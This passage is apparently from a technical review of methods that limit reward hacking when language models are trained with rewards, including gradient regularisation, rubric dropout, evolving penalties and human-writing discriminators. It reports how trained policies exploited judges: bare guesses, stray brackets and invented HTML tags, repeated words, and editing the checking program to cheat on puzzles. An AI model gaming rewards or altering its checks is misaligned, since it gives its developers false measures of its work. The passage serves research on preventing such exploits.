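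Ordinary training on the average reward is a fairer comparison, and in theory ROSA isn't always better. Suppose three of eight judges are correct and each group has eight answers. If the five mistaken judges all favour the same wrong answer, that answer has the highest average reward, so the best policy under ordinary training is always wrong, while ROSA's best policy would be right about 48% of the time. But if the five each favour a different wrong answer, the right answer has the highest average reward and ordinary training should learn to give it. ROSA's best policy would then be right only 27% of the time, because it would also give the five wrong answers.

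The AIME test measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. This metric suits a method that produces varied answers. It makes sense in mathematics, where a program can pick out the correct attempt, but it is a poor guide for advice, where users usually see only one answer. The judges were also simulated, and their errors were unrelated to style or length, so the experiment does not show how ROSA would perform with learned reward models of fiction.

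### Divided taste and mistaken judges

Pessimism avoids answers on which judges disagree, while ROSA keeps each judge's favourite. Which is better depends on why they disagree.

If the judges represent readers with different tastes, a low score from one of them isn't a mistake. In the ghost and rescue example, ROSA's best policy with two samples writes each judge's favourite 43% of the time and the compromise 14%. A reader who sees two stories and keeps the better one scores it 7.3 on average, compared with 6 if the policy always writes the compromise. But a reader who sees only one story scores it 5.6 on average, so even with divided tastes, ROSA helps mainly when readers can choose among several answers. ROSA could also make the policy easier to adapt to one user later, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as one of their aims.

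When one reward model is simply wrong, a policy that covers each model's top-scoring answer keeps the mistake. Suppose three equally weighted reward models score the original four answers, and only one overrates C, giving it 1.1 while the others give it 0.2. Training on the minimum or average score would drop C and reach a true quality of 1.0. ROSA's best policy would write C 6% of the time with two samples and 28% with four, for a true quality of 0.95 and 0.77 respectively. If all three models overrated C, every method would produce a policy that always writes C, with a true quality of 0.20.

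A developer often can't tell which situation applies, because disagreements among annotators mix differences in taste with careless judgments. An ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random seeds represents taste poorly, since all the models learned from the same annotators. Training separate reward models on different groups of readers would suit ROSA better. Even then, ROSA would keep any flaw that every group's model overrates, such as the sentimental epilogue in the earlier example.

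### Rewards for different qualities

Developers also combine rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li et al.) shows that the easier reward can dominate training even when each is reasonable on its own. In their theoretical model, the policy chooses between a shortcut that always earns the easier reward and an honest attempt that sometimes earns the harder one. If the two rewards are weighted equally, the shortcut earns more on average, and an idealised version of GRPO converges to it from any starting point.

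Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved within four attempts, the average answer length, and the share of answers that were both correct and short.

| Reward | Solved | Tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
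| Plain average | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the plain average of the rewards, the policy stopped working through problems and wrote bare guesses of about nine tokens. Giving brevity a small weight didn't help, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If no answer in a group is correct and one is short, the short answer gets the same advantage whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 1. Using the minimum of the rewards also failed. It gives no reward to a correct solution of more than 200 tokens, so the policy probably learned from guesses that happened to be right.

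Trust-Anchored Gating, the researchers' remedy, rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In this experiment, a short correct answer earned 1, a long correct one ½, and a wrong one 0. RLMR's penalty for broken constraints has a similar effect on writing scores. ROSA's experiment with answer lengths also had such a gate, since each of its reward functions required a correct answer. If brevity had been a separate reward function, it would have given short wrong answers some of its highest scores.

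Li and colleagues choose which reward should act as the gate, or anchor, by briefly training a separate policy on each one. They select the reward that moves its policy least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. In all their mathematics and programming settings, correctness moved the policy least, and the other reward moved it at least 2.8 times as far. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want. For stories, this test could favour a reward model just because it rewards familiar text and so moves the policy very little.

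## Correcting the reward during training

Covering several modes, or each judge's favourite, leaves the reward's errors in place. Other methods change the reward, or how training uses it, so that the policy gains less from those errors. Some need no description of the error, while others must first detect the policy exploiting it.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the answer changes the score a great deal. If a lighthouse story scores 9 with a particular phrase and 5 without it, the 9 is probably an error, because one phrase seldom matters that much to a reader. Gradient regularisation therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness:

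maximise J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

Here J is the average reward, ‖∇J‖ is the size of its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again on the same answers. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update to favour flatter regions. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling the answers.

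The supporting theory assumes that a policy picks points in a continuous space where true quality changes gradually. This assumption fits stories poorly because changing one sentence can ruin an ending, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

The win rates in the table are for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the reward model's training data and judged the results. For the school mathematics problems, a small language model judged the answers during training, and a program measured the final accuracy.

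| Training | Instructions, win rate | Mathematics, 0.5 billion | Mathematics, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The mathematics results are better evidence because the program shares none of the judge's weaknesses. Without a restraint, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. But the researchers didn't tune the KL penalty for these runs, and the regularised policies used a higher learning rate. They tuned both methods on the instruction task but stopped each run early based on its win rate in training, so that comparison reveals little about how the policies would perform in longer runs.

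They also tested a less direct way to reach flat regions, which is to replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, these resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. If each round of training reached its target distribution, i rounds at a given β would end at the same distribution as one round at β/i. In the four-answer example, ten rounds at a β of 0.1 would therefore produce C almost every time. But lowering β alone did not match the resets, so their benefit must come from the path that training takes.

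Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. A reward model that overrates every story with a sentimental epilogue might have such a region, because small changes to the stories wouldn't remove the extra reward. They report no measure of variety, and the penalty doesn't directly protect it. A policy that always gives the same answer has a gradient of zero, so the penalty would be zero even if that answer were always C.

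### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* varies the reward instead. At each training step, it hides a random share of each prompt's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. With 30 criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, it would score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same 15 criteria, then draw a new random set of 15 when the prompt came up again. The 16 answers have to be scored on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another.

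If the program drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales it, has

mean = (1 − f) · (lead on the full rubric)

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² · δ_k²

where w_k is a criterion's weight and δ_k is how far the answer's result on it exceeds the group average. Suppose one answer leads by about 1 on each of four criteria, and another leads by 4 on a single heavily weighted one. At a dropout rate of 50%, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion thus earns a less reliable reward. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as intuition for the method and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism.

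The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator, which scored responses to prompts that were not in the training data. The medical run without dropout is the earlier example in which the gold score began to fall near step 240. The table compares the peak score of policies with 8 billion parameters with their average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: later average | Science: peak | Science: later average |
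|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout, which hides some of the rubric's criteria, slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak when trained without dropout, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were hidden. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

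Nearly every result comes from a single run. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half its criteria hidden, whose later average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The two-point gain in the medical column could therefore be chance, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

A second version hides similar criteria together, so that the same trick can't keep earning reward through a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, compares only the later run of each kind. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

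Dropout also preserved some variety. Between steps 300 and 600, the science policy's average entropy was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with ordinary dropout and 0.356 with dropout that hid similar criteria together. Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. But entropy is only an indirect measure of variety, because a policy can vary its wording while giving the same answer.

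Hiding part of a rubric cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, over 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including content. A random half of such a rubric would, on average, be about as imbalanced.

### Penalties that follow the policy

Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, adds missing criteria as the policy reveals the need for them. It keeps a list of penalties and uses the reward

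r(x, y) − λ · (number of listed penalties that apply to y)

where r is the reward model's score. The list changes during training as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, examines 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above their group's average.
2. If it finds a flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a description that a judge can apply to a single answer.
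3. A second check discards the description if an existing penalty already covers it.
4. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the whole list. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks. For creative writing, they used the Bradley-Terry reward model from *LitBench*, which had judged machine-written stories poorly in earlier tests. For counselling, they used a private reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, which run from 0 to 100 for writing and from 1 to 6 for counselling.

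| Reward | Writing: best | Writing: final | Counselling: best | Counselling: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged these benchmarks, so its scores might favour answers without the flaws it had listed. When two other language models rescored the counselling conversations, the final differences were even larger, at 0.52 and 0.70 points. The researchers report no such check for the stories, and no human readers took part.

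In creative writing, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, later removed it, and restored it at step 45. Sentimental epilogues followed at step 50. Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The counselling policy trained without penalties began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none.

A penalty must be large enough to cancel the unearned reward. In the earlier example, a sentimental epilogue lowered a story's quality from 5 to 4 but raised its score to 6. With λ at 0.5, the value used in these experiments, the version with the epilogue would still score 5.5 and outscore the version without it.

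Unlike a judge that reads each answer alone, the model that proposes penalties in Dynalize can detect a habit spread across many answers. In principle, it could have caught the goblins in OpenAI's models. The paper tracks such habits but doesn't count how many distinct stories the policy writes for one prompt, so it's unclear whether suppressing the most common ending restores several others or just makes the next most common one dominant.

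### Human writing as a standard

Instead of listing flaws, a developer can reward the policy for resembling human writers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, a paper from MIT, train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human stories from the policy's. The policy earns

reward = (1 if the story passes a quality check, otherwise 0) · D

where D is the probability the discriminator gives to the story being human. The two models train together, so a habit that the policy overuses soon gives it away. A perfect discriminator would give a story with feature z the value

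D(z) = ρ(z) / (ρ(z) + π(z))

where ρ(z) and π(z) are the shares of human and policy stories with that feature. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. An ominous story that passed the check would earn 0.17 and any other 0.64.

This limits how far training can magnify a judge's bias. If ominous stories passed the check twice as often as others, ordinary training without a KL penalty would make them more and more common. With a perfect discriminator, ominous stories would receive the same reward as others once they made up about 26% of the stories given to the discriminator.

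Damani and colleagues' story experiment used about 25,000 highly rated Reddit stories and a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the quality check, a language model decided whether the policy's story was better than the human one for the same prompt. GPT-5.5 judged the final results. Training with both the quality check and the discriminator raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The discriminator alone barely changed the win rate, and the quality check alone did marginally better than the two together. But with the quality check alone, more than half of the policy's stories were ominous and about 30% were overwritten, which was true of almost none of the human stories. Adding the discriminator widened the range of tones, genres and other features, and brought their proportions closer to those in human stories. KL penalties were less effective at this at every strength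 they tried.

These measurements came from 200 stories and a test set of 200 prompts, so they probably describe variety across prompts. A policy could match human proportions overall and still answer each prompt in only one way. When the researchers gave the discriminator the stories themselves, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories grew and shrank erratically. They therefore gave it short machine-written descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, so it can't penalise a flaw the descriptions leave out.

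They tested reward hacking on number puzzles where the policy could edit the program that checked its solution. With the discriminator, the policy cheated on about 1% of answers, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Every policy trained with the check but no discriminator cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. The examples to imitate came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating, so this result is about imitating a model's mostly honest answers, not human writing.

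*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* uses a discriminator in the same way for chord accompaniment, where policies otherwise exploit rewards for coherence and become repetitive. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, instead use rubrics aligned with human experts' judgments to train research agents to write better. Better criteria could fill gaps in a rubric, but the policy could still exploit mistakes a model makes when applying them.

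### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing a single bias often shifts the policy towards another. For example, suppose the length and confidence of the reference model's answers follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers hedge more. If the reward divided by β is length plus confidence, the target raises the average of each by 0.5. If a developer then removes length from the reward, average length falls to 0.5 below the reference model's, and the rise in average confidence doubles to 1 because the reward no longer favours longer, less confident answers.

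Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct four times at each of three values of λ.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

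Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of sycophancy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage. It may have done so partly by penalizing the extra tokens needed to express uncertainty. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which would reduce the reward by 0.7 points at the strongest setting. The experiment doesn't separate this direct effect from the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher.

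Ordinary tests can miss such a change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful substitution, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. The outcome also depends on the reference model. In the simple model above, for example, removing the reward for length would leave confidence unchanged if the two features were uncorrelated. A developer therefore has to train a policy, or at least select among its samples, and check features other than the corrected one. None of the 30 bias-correction papers that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough information to rule out substitution.

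They also retested a published correction for length bias. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same chat prompt, four of the five reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. GRPO and RLOO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is more relevant to them than the correlation across all prompts.

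The objection applies most directly to evolving penalties, which subtract reward for named features. Dynalize reports a similar problem after retraining its counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted known exploits. The model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy exploited it in mostly different ways. The Dynalize method can respond when the policy replaces one exploit with another, because it keeps examining the current policy's answers. In counselling, it added penalties for unrequested psychology lessons at step 25 and for close variants at steps 102 and 177, which suggests that the policy did make such replacements. The rise in benchmark scores suggests that any new flaws did less harm than the old ones.

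The other methods don't remove a named bias, so the theory covers them less directly, but under each one the policy could still shift to behaviour the method doesn't correct. Gradient regularisation could move it from exploiting a sharp error to exploiting a broad one. Under Rubric Dropout, it can still gain reward from anything that satisfies most criteria at once, such as length. With a discriminator, it can still change whatever the descriptions omit. Damani and colleagues tracked 15 features of the trained policy's stories, which comes closest to the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

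### Correction and variety together

Correcting the reward and preserving variety can work together, though not always well. Suppose a penalty lowers the score of C, the overrated answer in the four-answer example. The table shows the target's true quality at a β of 0.01 under ordinary training and under MARA, which gives equal probability to every answer that scores at least 0.9.

| Penalty on C | C's score | Ordinary target | MARA target |
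|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the correction is too small, MARA loses less quality than ordinary training. A penalty of 0.15 is enough for ordinary training, because C then scores below the good stories, but MARA still gives C a third of the probability because C's score passes the threshold. With a large enough penalty, both methods reach full quality. MARA then splits its answers evenly between A and B. Ordinary training very nearly does the same here, but MARA would do so even if one of them had been much rarer in the reference model or had scored slightly lower.

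The MIT discriminator already combines the two aims, since it lowers the reward for whatever the policy overuses. DARLING also gives common answers a lower reward, but it compares the policy's answers only with one another. The discriminator compares them with human writing, so it doesn't reward a rare kind of story just for being different.

The experiments on gradient regularisation, Rubric Dropout, evolving penalties and the discriminator used baselines such as ordinary reward training and KL penalties. None of the experiments included MARA, DARLING or another diversity-preserving objective, so they can't show whether correcting the reward protects a policy better than preserving diversity, or whether combining the two would add their gains.
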